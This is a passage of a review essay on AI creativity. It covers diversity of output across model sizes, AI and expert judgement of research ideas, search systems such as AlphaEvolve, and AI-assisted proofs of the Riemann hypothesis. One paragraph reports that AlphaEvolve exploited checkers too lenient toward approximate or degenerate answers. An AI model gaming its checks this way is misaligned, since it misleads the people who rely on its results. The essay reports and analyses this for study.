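The smallest Llama model gave the most varied answers, but its low utility shows that many were poor. Gemma 2 2B is a better counterexample to the idea that capability brings creativity, because it had the highest utility of all 20 models despite an MMLU-Pro score of only 16%.

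### Correctness rises, novelty doesn't

Other studies have looked for the same pattern in tasks where correctness is easier to establish. *CreativeBench* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses programming problems based on two of Boden's kinds of creativity. The combining problems require code that merges techniques from different domains. The exploring problems forbid the technique that an earlier solution relied on, so the model has to find another. A program's creativity score is its quality (whether it passes the tests) multiplied by its novelty (how much its code differs from the earlier solutions).

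Across six Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the share of working programs rose with size, while novelty fell or leveled off. The creativity score still increased, mainly because more programs worked. The novelty average includes programs that fail, which may inflate small models' scores, since a broken program can easily look unlike a working one.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoid this difficulty in *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* by counting only successes. They asked models for molecules with a given property, such as the ability to enter the brain, and calculated the fraction of molecules that met the requirement, were missing from a reference database and did not repeat another molecule in the batch. For Llama 3, the fraction fell from 0.556 with 8 billion parameters to 0.205 with 70 billion. For Llama 3.1, it fell from 0.394 to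 0.126.

The larger models made fewer chemical errors, but they repeated themselves so often that they produced fewer usable new molecules. The small models' advantage probably depends on how easy the requirement is to meet, because variety doesn't help if every candidate fails. When the molecule had to bind to a particular protein, success rates were close to zero.

In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) measured variety and success separately. At each step of a solution, they sampled ten continuations, grouped those with the same meaning, and calculated the *entropy* of the groups, which is zero if all ten mean the same and highest if all ten differ. AI judges scored how well the finished solution worked. On problems that require unusual uses of everyday objects, the 405B version of Llama 3.1 scored nearly twice as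 high for success as the 8B version (0.51 compared with 0.27), but almost the same for entropy (2.08 compared with 2.13).

However, variety had little room to change. The highest possible entropy for ten samples is 2.30, assuming natural logarithms, and all 14 models scored between 1.96 and 2.19 on these problems. The test may be too coarse to detect a gain or a loss. Still, variety and success were only weakly correlated, which shows that they are not always opposed. Tao and colleagues, by contrast, found a correlation of −0.72 between success and the structural diversity of molecules.

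### Exceptions to the trend

The decline in variety is less regular than it should be if capability itself caused it. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) repeatedly asked Llama models where travelers from one airport would fly, with 300 destinations to choose from. Over 20 attempts, the 8B model named 100 destinations, the 70B model 32 and the 405B model 54. NoveltyBench results show the same dip at 70B.

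A difference in training could explain the dip in NoveltyBench, because the 70B model is from a later release, Llama 3.3, than the 8B and 405B models. The benchmark scores that Schapiro and colleagues compiled include both 70B versions. On the Hivemind measure of variety (1 minus the average similarity), Llama 3.2 3B scored 0.20, Llama 3.1 8B 0.19 and Llama 3.1 70B 0.18, while MMLU-Pro scores rose from 22% to 63%. Llama 3.3 70B then fell to 0.13, although its MMLU-Pro score was only three points higher. The new release at the same size therefore reduced variety more than a 23-fold increase in parameters did. This is only one family of models, and size clearly mattered for the molecules and for Gemma 2.

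*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) compared assessments of psychotherapy cases written by large and small versions of four models. The smaller version's answers differed more from those of other models in the Claude and Mistral pairs, while the larger version's did in the Gemma and DeepSeek pairs. Size had no consistent effect here either, although the study measured how much a model's answers differed from other models' answers, not how much they varied among themselves.

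Longer reasoning doesn't reliably narrow answers either. Wang and colleagues found that reasoning modes improved creativity scores on exploring problems but hardly improved them on combining problems. In Tan and colleagues' data, switching on reasoning in Qwen3 32B raised entropy slightly for research ideas (from 1.66 to 1.72), lowered it slightly for the everyday objects (from 2.08 to 2.02) and left it unchanged for stories.

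### Can a model trained on old text produce anything new?

A more fundamental argument holds that low variety is inevitable. A base model learns to match its training data as closely as possible, and the data contain only what people have already written. On this view, even a perfect model could only repeat or average old ideas.

The argument rests on a confusion between the texts and the process that produced them. People who write often have new ideas, so a model that matched their behavior exactly would have new ideas about as often as they do. Huang and colleagues cite a related view from Jacob Andreas, who in 2022 described language models as models of the agents that produced their training data. The strongest version of the argument, that a model can produce nothing new, is also false, since GPT-5.4 solved a mathematics problem that nobody had solved before.

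A base model might imitate ordinary writing very well but original thinking quite badly. People rarely have important new ideas, and a model learns rare events least well because it sees few examples of them. Published text also leaves out most of the failed attempts that led to an idea.

Post-training can make this better or worse. Suppose the base model produces a new idea once in 10,000 attempts and an ordinary answer half the time. If the new idea earns one more point of reward than the ordinary answer and b is 0.1, training multiplies its odds relative to that answer by about 22,000, making it over four times as likely. If the two were equal in quality and the reward had the typicality bias described earlier, the new idea would practically disappear. Under the formula, an answer with a starting probability of zero stays at zero. Language models rarely assign exactly zero to anything,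 but a probability can be so low that the answer never appears during training and so is never rewarded.

### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to change the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes *verbalized sampling*, in which the user asks the model for several answers with probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, and then draws one at random according to those probabilities. This can help because tuned models can often describe a range of answers that they fail to produce when asked for one at a time. But the model may write nearly the same list each time, as the tuned Llama 3.2 3B did on the word-naming test, which limits the variety to the length of the list. The guide also warns that too much diversity makes answers random and unhelpful.

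Rewording a request also has a measurable effect on variety. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five alternatives to "Write a metaphor about" a topic, such as telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images. With the most effective wordings, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that an AI model could classify, but the share it couldn't classify roughly doubled. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. Much of the gain may be in wording and imagery. They didn't measure whether quality suffered.

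Mixing models adds little variety. Vega-Barbas and colleagues scored diversity on a scale from 1 (sixteen identical answers) to 16 (sixteen answers with nothing in common). Answers from sixteen different models scored 1.69 on average, compared with 1.43 for sixteen answers from a single model. The true benefit is somewhat larger, because slight variations in the single model's prompts raised its score, but it is still small given that it requires running fifteen more models.

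Search and *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern to a model's internal activity, can raise creativity scores without making answers less correct. For the search, Wang and colleagues used a program that repeatedly alters the prompt and keeps the versions that work best. On combining problems, it raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's creativity score from 0.509 to 0.605 and its share of working programs from 36% to 39%. For Qwen2.5 7B, however, search made more programs work but slightly reduced novelty, so a higher creativity score doesn't always mean more original code. Steering alone raised Qwen's score only from 0.168 to 0.174. The search also requires many extra runs of the model.

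Developers can also change the training. In the formula, a bonus for unusual answers exactly as strong as the typicality bias would cancel it and restore the original range. A larger bonus would favor answers merely because they were strange. *Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) evaluates this kind of approach, training for creativity itself, on part of NoveltyBench. The benchmark is a suitable test because strange answers of low quality earn little utility. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that some models are too varied for the data they are supposed to match, and that further training on examples can increase or reduce variety to bring it closer to the target.

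### A limit of capability or an effect of training?

Most of the repetition appears to come from training and to be removable. Base models give far more varied answers than their tuned versions, Command R+ kept much of its variety after tuning, and tuned models can still describe alternatives that they almost never choose. Output diversity is therefore largely separable from general capability in the causal sense, even though the two are negatively correlated across current models. That correlation could weaken or reverse if developers began to reward variety.

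It is less certain that the easy remedies can recover a wide range of *good* ideas. A base model's extra variety includes many poor answers, and so far there is clearer evidence that the remedies change how models express ideas than that they change how many ideas models have. A better experiment would sample thousands of answers each from a base model and its tuned version, discard the bad ones by the same standard, and count the different ideas that remain. If the base model had more left, tuning would have hidden good ideas the model could already produce. If the numbers were similar, most of the lost variety would have been worthless.

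## Judging which new ideas are good

A wide range of ideas is only useful to someone who can pick out the good ones. In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell described creative thought as *blind variation and selective retention*, by analogy with evolution. A thinker produces many variations on an idea, compares them with some standard and keeps the few that meet it. "Blind" means that the thinker doesn't know in advance which variations will work, not that the variations are random.

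The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later applied this account to the careers of scientists and artists. The number of important works a person produced was roughly proportional to their total output, and the periods with the most successes also tended to have the most failures. If great scientists could easily recognize their best ideas, they would presumably publish fewer bad ones. Even expert judgment is therefore an imperfect standard for AI.

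### How much a better judge is worth

Suppose the quality of ideas follows a bell curve, and a judge's scores have a correlation of r with quality. If the judge picks the highest-scoring of n ideas, then

average quality of the pick = r × average quality of the best of n ideas

where quality is in standard deviations above the average idea. The same r determines how often the judge can tell which of two random ideas is better:

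share of pairs judged correctly = 1/2 + arcsin(r) ÷ π

The table combines the two formulas.

| Pairs judged correctly | r | Quality of the pick from 10 ideas | From 100 ideas | From 1,000 ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.90 | 1.47 | 1.91 |
| 80% | 0.81 | 1.24 | 2.03 | 2.62 |
| 100% | 1 | 1.54 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

A judge who can identify the better of two ideas 70% of the time will, on average, choose a better idea from ten candidates than a judge who is right 60% of the time will choose from a hundred. A model that can produce almost unlimited ideas therefore gains little from producing so many if it judges them poorly.

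New ideas are easy to judge when there is a quick way to check them. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where testing a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. A laboratory that can afford ten experiments a year has to choose them well, an ability scientists call *taste*. It is hard to find out whether taste improves with general capability in fields like biomedicine, because nothing quickly shows who was right. Most researchers instead compare models' judgments with experts'.

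### What scientists thought of AI hypotheses

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest such comparison. It covers 121,640 preprints (papers posted online, usually before peer review) in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An AI model extracted the puzzle behind each paper, the background facts and the authors' hypotheses. Then 26 other language models, given only the puzzle and the background, each proposed as many hypotheses as the authors had.

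The researchers then sent each paper's authors five of these hypotheses to rate from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable answers, for a total of 25,139 sets of ratings.

Average ratings were near the middle of the scale in every field. Social scientists gave slightly lower ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability than those in other fields. Raters were only slightly more willing to pursue hypotheses they considered more novel. An extra point for novelty went with 0.12 points more willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.31 for probability.

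The seven reasoning models proposed hypotheses about as varied as those of the human authors, while the 19 models without reasoning tended to converge on similar ideas. Model size alone did not explain the difference. This is evidence that reasoning helps with variety, at least in this task, but not that it helps a model recognize which hypotheses are good.

*Null hypotheses*, which predict that an expected effect is absent, appeared in only 0.8% of papers, and every model proposed them even less often. In 90.6% of the cases where a paper contained one, no model proposed one. Proposing a useful null hypothesis requires judgment, because the model has to identify an effect that experts expect and find a reason to doubt it. The training data may contain few examples, since journals seldom publish failures to find an effect. Post-training is a less likely cause, because base models did not consistently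 propose more null hypotheses than tuned ones.

### AI judges and experts

Bao and colleagues also gave three AI models (Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research) the same rating instructions as the scientists. No model's ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure. The models scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle, whereas the scientists rated weak ideas harshly.

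Like AI judges of stories, the AI judges of hypotheses seemed to favor AI work. DeepSeek R1 gave AI hypotheses an average novelty score of 7.30 and the authors' own hypotheses 6.20, and the gap was wider for Gemini (6.67 and 4.36). *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found a similar conflict over research questions. AI judges considered model-written questions more novel, but experts preferred those based on the authors' work.

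A correlation of 0.35 is about as weak as the agreement between human reviewers. In reviews of 26,731 conference submissions, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers preferred the same paper in 61% of pairs, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.34 by the formula above. But the tasks were different, and the AI judges did worse at ranking hypotheses that the same scientist had rated. For novelty, rankings based on their scores were no better than chance. When the judges compared two hypotheses directly, they were right 53–61% of the time.

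AI reviewers can also be too harsh, so leniency isn't the underlying problem. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), four models reviewed 200 published papers from 20 journals, including *Nature* and *Science*. They recommended major revision or rejection in 75.6% of reviews, ranging from 17.5% to 100% by model. When Hamroun planted a flaw in each paper, the models detected between 17% and 60.5% of the flaws. A judge that is too kind or too harsh on average can still rank papers correctly, but these models often failed to distinguish good work from bad.

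### Can models tell whether an idea is new?

Judging novelty is only one part of taste, and it should be one of the easier parts for a model that has read most of the literature. *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and other institutions, tested this with papers submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading AI conference. It compared papers ranked in the top tenth of their area, whose originality most reviewers praised and none disputed, with papers ranked in the bottom tenth, whose originality most reviewers disputed and none praised.

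A second test replaced the second group with ideas that Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced in a single attempt. A computer science professor compared 30 of these pairs without knowing the sources and preferred the human idea every time.

The table shows how well six models classified single ideas as novel or not. The score gives equal weight to novel and unoriginal ideas. A perfect judge would get 100, and random guessing would get about 50.

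| Judge | Human ideas only | Human and AI ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7 | 69.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.7 | 78.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.5 | 88.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 75.2 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 70.5 |

Stronger Claude models did better, but GPT-5.1 beat both of its successors. GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any model in the table, scored only 78 on the second test, even with unlimited web searches.

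Even these rankings depend on the wording of the instructions. When Sternlicht and colleagues removed a warning against trivial ideas, Opus 4.6 fell to 73.9 on the human ideas and GPT-5.4 rose to 76.6, which reversed their order. In another experiment, models had to choose the more novel of two ideas, one human and one AI. GPT-5.4's accuracy was 52.6 percentage points higher when the prompt mentioned that reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not. The prompt didn't identify the novel idea, so GPT-5.4 must already have been able to pick it out in many of the pairs. Poor judgment can therefore occur partly because a model doesn't use an ability it has.

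More reasoning did not reliably help. When the researchers reduced it, Opus 4.6 lost 6.7 points on the human ideas and GPT-5.4 gained 6. Giving the judges related papers also had mixed effects. One judge accepted an idea that combined two concepts, but rejected it as a mere combination after seeing earlier papers on each. By that standard, nothing produced by combinational creativity, the first of Boden's three kinds, would count as new.

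AI judges may also favor work that claims to be novel. Kousha and Thelwall (2026), in *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, analyzed 99,245 articles from a British research assessment. ChatGPT gave higher scores to articles whose abstracts contained phrases claiming novelty, and in 30 of 34 fields the difference was larger for originality than for significance and rigor. Some of this difference could be justified, since researchers have more reason to call their work original when it is.

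### Ideas that look better on paper

Experts can also misjudge proposals. In 2024 Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto reported that language-processing researchers rated an AI system's research ideas as more novel than those of fellow experts. For their follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), they randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea from either the AI system or an expert to carry out. Each spent over 100 hours on the project and wrote a short paper, which experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from.

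Scores fell more for the AI ideas than for the human ideas on every measure, including novelty. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas moved ahead on many measures. The trial was small and used ideas from a 2024 model, so it is weak evidence about today's systems, but it does show that experts' ratings of untested proposals can be misleading.

Newer AI agents can carry out their own ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes *A Society of AI Scientists*, a November 2026 study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, mostly about small language models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit the papers.

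Two Gemini models compared 202 of the studies with similar human preprints on a 10-point scale. The agents' studies scored 2.01 points higher for experimental rigor, but 0.39 lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. The true novelty gap may be larger, because AI judges tend to favor AI ideas. The study's own tests also give reason to doubt such judges, because all 21 text-only configurations failed a simple check with scrambled text.

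The gap was much larger in a comparison of what the papers contributed. Among 166 human papers on continual learning (how models can learn new things without forgetting old ones), 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' 125 studies on the subject. This comparison favors people, however, because the human papers had all been accepted by major conferences, while the agents' studies had not been through any selection.

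The agents judged each other's work more reliably when they could run code. Referees that saw only the text caught the flaw in 11 of 16 faulty drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. One editor turned 276 criticisms into programs and ran them on the studies' data. About half of the major criticisms overturned the main conclusion, compared with a fifth of the minor ones.

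### Better experiments, but not better questions

Some parts of taste are improving quickly. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model used the results to plan the next ones. Sherburn measured how much computing a model's experiments needed to reach a human expert's score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert (uncertainty range 1.15 to 4.37). The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before, but their final scores have not started improving faster in the same way.

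These models can correct a bad choice after the next experiment, but someone choosing a research question may not learn for years whether it was a good one. Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, asked 19 OpenAI and Anthropic models, from GPT-3.5 to Claude Fable 5.2, to propose studies of American politics. Human and AI graders compared the proposals with condensed versions of papers by the political economist James Snyder, without knowing which were which.

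GPT-4's research designs beat Snyder's in only 9% of comparisons, while designs from nearly all the 2026 models usually won. But the research questions those models proposed still mostly lost. If designing studies and proposing questions depended equally on general capability, the two skills should have improved together.

But the human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. If experts share no standard, models can't learn one from them, and a test can't show whether a model has good taste. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) reduced this problem in *TASTE* by letting AI safety researchers discuss their disagreements about research proposals and keeping only judgments they were confident in. They estimate that human researchers agree with the resulting preferences on 77% of the 92 pairs of proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed on 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points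 because there were so few pairs. The model was very likely worse than the researchers, and may have been little better than chance.

### Do experts just prefer familiar ideas?

Most of these studies treat experts' preferences as correct, but experts may reward familiar ideas and so underrate very original ones. The survey of scientists partly supports this objection. Respondents were more willing to pursue hypotheses that resembled their own, even after Bao and colleagues controlled for the respondents' ratings of each hypothesis's novelty, feasibility and probability.

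They did not mistake familiar ideas for new ones, though. When a hypothesis was 0.1 closer to their own in cosine similarity, they rated it about 0.3 points lower for novelty and 0.3 points higher for probability. The objection therefore applies more to what scientists choose to pursue than to their ratings of novelty. The respondents also knew that AI had written the hypotheses, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue them, whatever ratings they had given.

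*IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the literature up to 2025 and measured how closely their research proposals matched papers from 2026. The models reached only about 18% of the human level at matching ideas. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst in blind expert review, which suggests that these were weak ideas rather than good, original ones that researchers had missed.

These reviewers could also have been biased against unfamiliar ideas. The best test would be to carry out ideas that experts reject. The trial by Si and colleagues comes closest so far because it assigned ideas at random. It gives the objection little support, since the AI ideas looked worse after they were carried out.

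### Is taste separate or merely untrained?

A small model can learn to predict experts' preferences better than much larger ones do. Bao and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, on pairs of hypotheses that the same scientist had rated differently. They trained separate versions for different fields and tested them on pairs left out of the training data. The table shows how often each judge chose the same hypothesis as the scientist.

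| Judge | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, trained on biology ratings | 69% | 62% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained on social science ratings | 64% | 62% | 67% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, trained on general human preferences | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, no special training | 43% | 41% | 55% |

The larger models therefore probably had the relevant knowledge but had not learned to weigh it as these scientists do. Their poor results are unlikely to mean that this kind of taste requires very high general capability. In this narrow sense, taste looks separable from general capability, and models seem mostly untrained in it.

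The comparison was not quite fair, because Qwen3-14B had trained on ratings from the same group of scientists whose preferences it then had to predict. A better experiment would train models of several sizes on the same ratings. If the larger models did better, taste would depend on general capability, and training would only bring it out.

Predicting what today's scientists like is also different from recognizing ideas that will succeed. Bao and colleagues expect their model to need retraining as fields change. A judge with current tastes could be especially bad at recognizing the ideas Boden calls transformational, because they break the rules it has learned.

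Training a model to choose good research questions is harder than training it on tasks where a benchmark can score each attempt, because experts often disagree about which questions are good and the results may take years to arrive. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop methods for reducing ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, such as deception, using benchmarks to measure progress. The best of these methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, and giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

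## Discovery where a correct answer can be checked

Those agents didn't need much taste, because they could use a benchmark to check whether each method worked. When answers can be checked this way, a model can propose many, test them all and keep those that pass. Computer scientists call this *generate-and-test* search. It follows Campbell's account of creative thought, except that a machine does the selecting.

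### Average quality and variety

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

chance of at least one success in k tries = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A one-in-a-thousand chance of success on each try becomes a 63% chance of at least one success after 1,000 tries. Suppose the quality of a model's ideas follows a bell curve, and the checker accepts any idea with quality above 3. Model B's ideas are better than model A's on average, but B's ideas are more alike.

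| Model | Average quality | Spread (standard deviation) | Chance per try | Chance in 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 0.13% | 74% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00003% | 0.03% |
| B after an upgrade | 2 | 0.5 | 2.3% | nearly 100% |

A beats the original B easily because success depends only on how many standard deviations the average is below the bar, which is 3 for A and 5 for B. A large enough rise in B's average reverses the result. B matches A when its average reaches 1.5, and at 2 it needs about 44 tries per success, compared with A's 741.

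A harder problem reverses it again. If the bar is at 5, the upgraded B falls short by six standard deviations and A by five, which makes each of A's tries about 290 times as likely to succeed. So if greater capability raises the average and narrows the spread, it should help with most problems and may hurt with the very hardest. (Real ideas need not follow a bell curve, least of all at the extremes.)

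The tries also have to differ. If A has only 50 ideas and repeats each one 20 times, its chance in 1,000 tries drops from 74% to about 7%. The loss of variety in post-training could reduce the chance of discovery in this way.

A checker is more useful if it can test an answer in pieces. Suppose a proof has 20 steps, and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. If the checker can test only complete proofs, each try has a one in 10^20 chance of success. If it can test single steps, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 200 in all. However, the checker can confirm only that a step is valid, not that it leads toward the theorem, so even in mathematics, search still requires some taste in choosing which steps to attempt.

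### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system of the same name that searches for computer programs. A person supplies a starting program, marks the parts the system may change, and writes an evaluator that scores any version. AlphaEvolve then puts some earlier programs from its database into a prompt, along with their scores, and language models propose edits. In the original version, a fast Gemini model supplied many proposals and a stronger one supplied fewer but better ones.

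The evaluator runs each edited program, starting with tests that take little compute so that bad programs fail early. Promising programs go into the database and are used in later prompts. The database keeps programs of different kinds because otherwise the descendants of one early success would soon fill it.

In the best-known result, AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers using 48 multiplications. The schoolbook method takes 64, and applying Volker Strassen's 1969 method twice takes 49. People chose the problem and wrote a search procedure as the starting program, and AlphaEvolve rewrote that procedure until it found the new method. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

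Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Results got worse when every proposal had to start from the original program, and when only a small language model made the proposals. Search and general capability therefore both help, and a developer can improve one without improving the other. This means discovery with checkable answers is partly separable, in the causal sense, from the capability of the underlying model.

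A search will also exploit flaws in its checker. In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems and found that it was good at exploiting evaluators that were too forgiving of approximate or degenerate answers. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, is much stricter, but it has had bugs that allowed proofs of 0 = 1, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) notes in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*. This is why mathematicians ran several different checking programs on the apparent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which passed within a day, according to Yates (2026) in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

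### What AI contributed to the mathematics of 2026

When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest set of mathematics problems, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. The problems test convergent thinking at a very high level, and solving them may take ingenuity. But people wrote the problems and already knew the answers, so nothing the model finds is historically new.

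The open problems that AI solved that autumn are better evidence. The greatest of them was the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which implies that the number of primes up to any point never strays far from a simple estimate. In technical terms, it says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. On October 6, OpenAI released a large batch of AI-generated results, including a proof that the zeros are at most 3/8 away from the line. Until then, mathematicians couldn't exclude distances arbitrarily close to 1/2. (Even the size of the batch depends on who is counting. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, gives 722 manuscripts, while Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) gives 377 results.)

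Human experts have analyzed this proof, so we know what kind of idea it contains. Quanta Magazine reports that it introduced no new concepts, although mathematicians had long expected that a proof would need them. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the proof partly relies on, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". People had developed those ideas, and the AI found how to fit them together. This is combining in Boden's classification, and it was enough to settle a question that specialists had failed to settle for generations.

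Six weeks later, on November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Claude had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis that summer, though it made progress on a related problem, as Howlett reported in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*. By Alpöge's account, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he was trying to combine two quite different ideas that appeared together in a simplified setting, and he guided the work to the real situation that resembled it. From there, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

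One of Claude's suggestions came out of an attempt to imitate an earlier argument by Sergei Stepanov, for a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument uses an auxiliary function that vanishes many times over at each solution of an equation. Since a function of limited degree has a limited number of zeros, the equation can't have too many solutions. This is hard to imitate with whole numbers, because making anything vanish many times over would require something like differentiating them. Ideas from the simplified setting led Alpöge and Claude to try a chain of *theta lifts*, a known way of turning one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the length of the chain, which is about √X links for primes up to X, or a thousand links for primes up to a million. Alpöge says there were dozens of such moments.

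Marcus (2026) argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that current AI could not have done this alone, because an exceptional mathematician steered it throughout. Alpöge's account is consistent with that. It also fits the example of the 20-step proof, since he seems to have contributed most by choosing a direction, which Lean cannot check. But the account comes from one participant, who works for the company that makes Claude. Only a rerun without Alpöge's hints could show how much of his guidance was necessary.

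It is less clear whether the key idea was a new concept. After a very early look, Terence Tao (2026) wrote in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof appears to use the full power of two modern bodies of theory, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* maps the proof component by component, and the components are largely existing tools, such as theta lifts and Galois representations. Both sources suggest that the proof recombines existing mathematics on a huge scale.

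Zador tried to measure this in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, which sorted the steps of five Lean proofs, two found with AI and three by people, into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the most fields (12) and had the largest share of links between steps in different fields (29%). However, Zador isn't a mathematician, the sorting was done automatically from file names and the names of results, and a very long proof has more chances to draw on different fields. Michael Rubinstein reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) that computer checks had confirmed a much shorter version of 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. It would be interesting to see whether the shorter proof is equally broad.

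According to Zador, Tao said in March that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a connection between previously unconnected areas. So far the proof looks like a connection, but mathematicians haven't fully worked through it, and its 17 million lines could easily contain a new concept under an unhelpful name. Alpöge also described one of the two starting ideas as "new and shocking", so even the human part of the work may have involved more than recombining existing ideas.

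Two other results used less surprising methods. On the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow can break down in finite time. Williams (2026) explains in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that their proof was stronger than one OpenAI had released in September. Tao wrote that the proof follows one of the expected approaches, which is to build an approximate solution numerically and then prove that an exact one lies close by. This is exploring in Boden's sense, because experts knew the approach but hadn't managed to carry it out.

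The other result concerns the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts how often different *class groups* occur. A class group measures how badly unique factorization fails in a number system larger than the whole numbers. Radar Digital reported in *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (December 2026) that a team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 did the work, with guidance from the mathematician Carlo Pagano. A computer checked the main theorems. DeepMind posted the papers only on December 2, and it is too early to say whether the main idea is new.

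Across these cases, creativity and general capability improved together, and very quickly. In mid-2025, models could barely start on Tier 4 problems, and little more than a year later their successors solved famous open problems. However, developers spent that year training models on mathematics in particular, so the two could have improved together without being the same ability. Nearly all the evidence also comes from combining and exploring.

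### Solving a problem without understanding it

Twenty-five Fields Medal winners, including Tao, accepted in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026) that AI can now solve major problems, but declared that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal, understanding. The proxy used to work because a person who solved a famous problem usually had to understand something new and could then explain it.

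The Riemann proof came two months later and illustrates their point. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede) goes further and argues that a proof must give people insight to count as a proof.

That definition seems too strict. Mathematicians have proved hundreds of results that assume the Riemann hypothesis, and the proof means that all of them now hold unconditionally, whether or not anyone can follow it. The proof is therefore both new and useful, which meets the standard definition of creativity. But the medallists' weaker claim is sound, and it limits what we can infer from a count of solved problems. The count measures how well AI produces answers that pass a checker. It is weak evidence about whether AI can produce ideas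 that people find illuminating, because nobody has a checker for those.

### Does training with a checker add new solutions?

Developers also use checkers during training. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model attempts many problems, a checker marks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If this only makes a model faster at finding solutions it could already find, it improves efficiency more than creativity.

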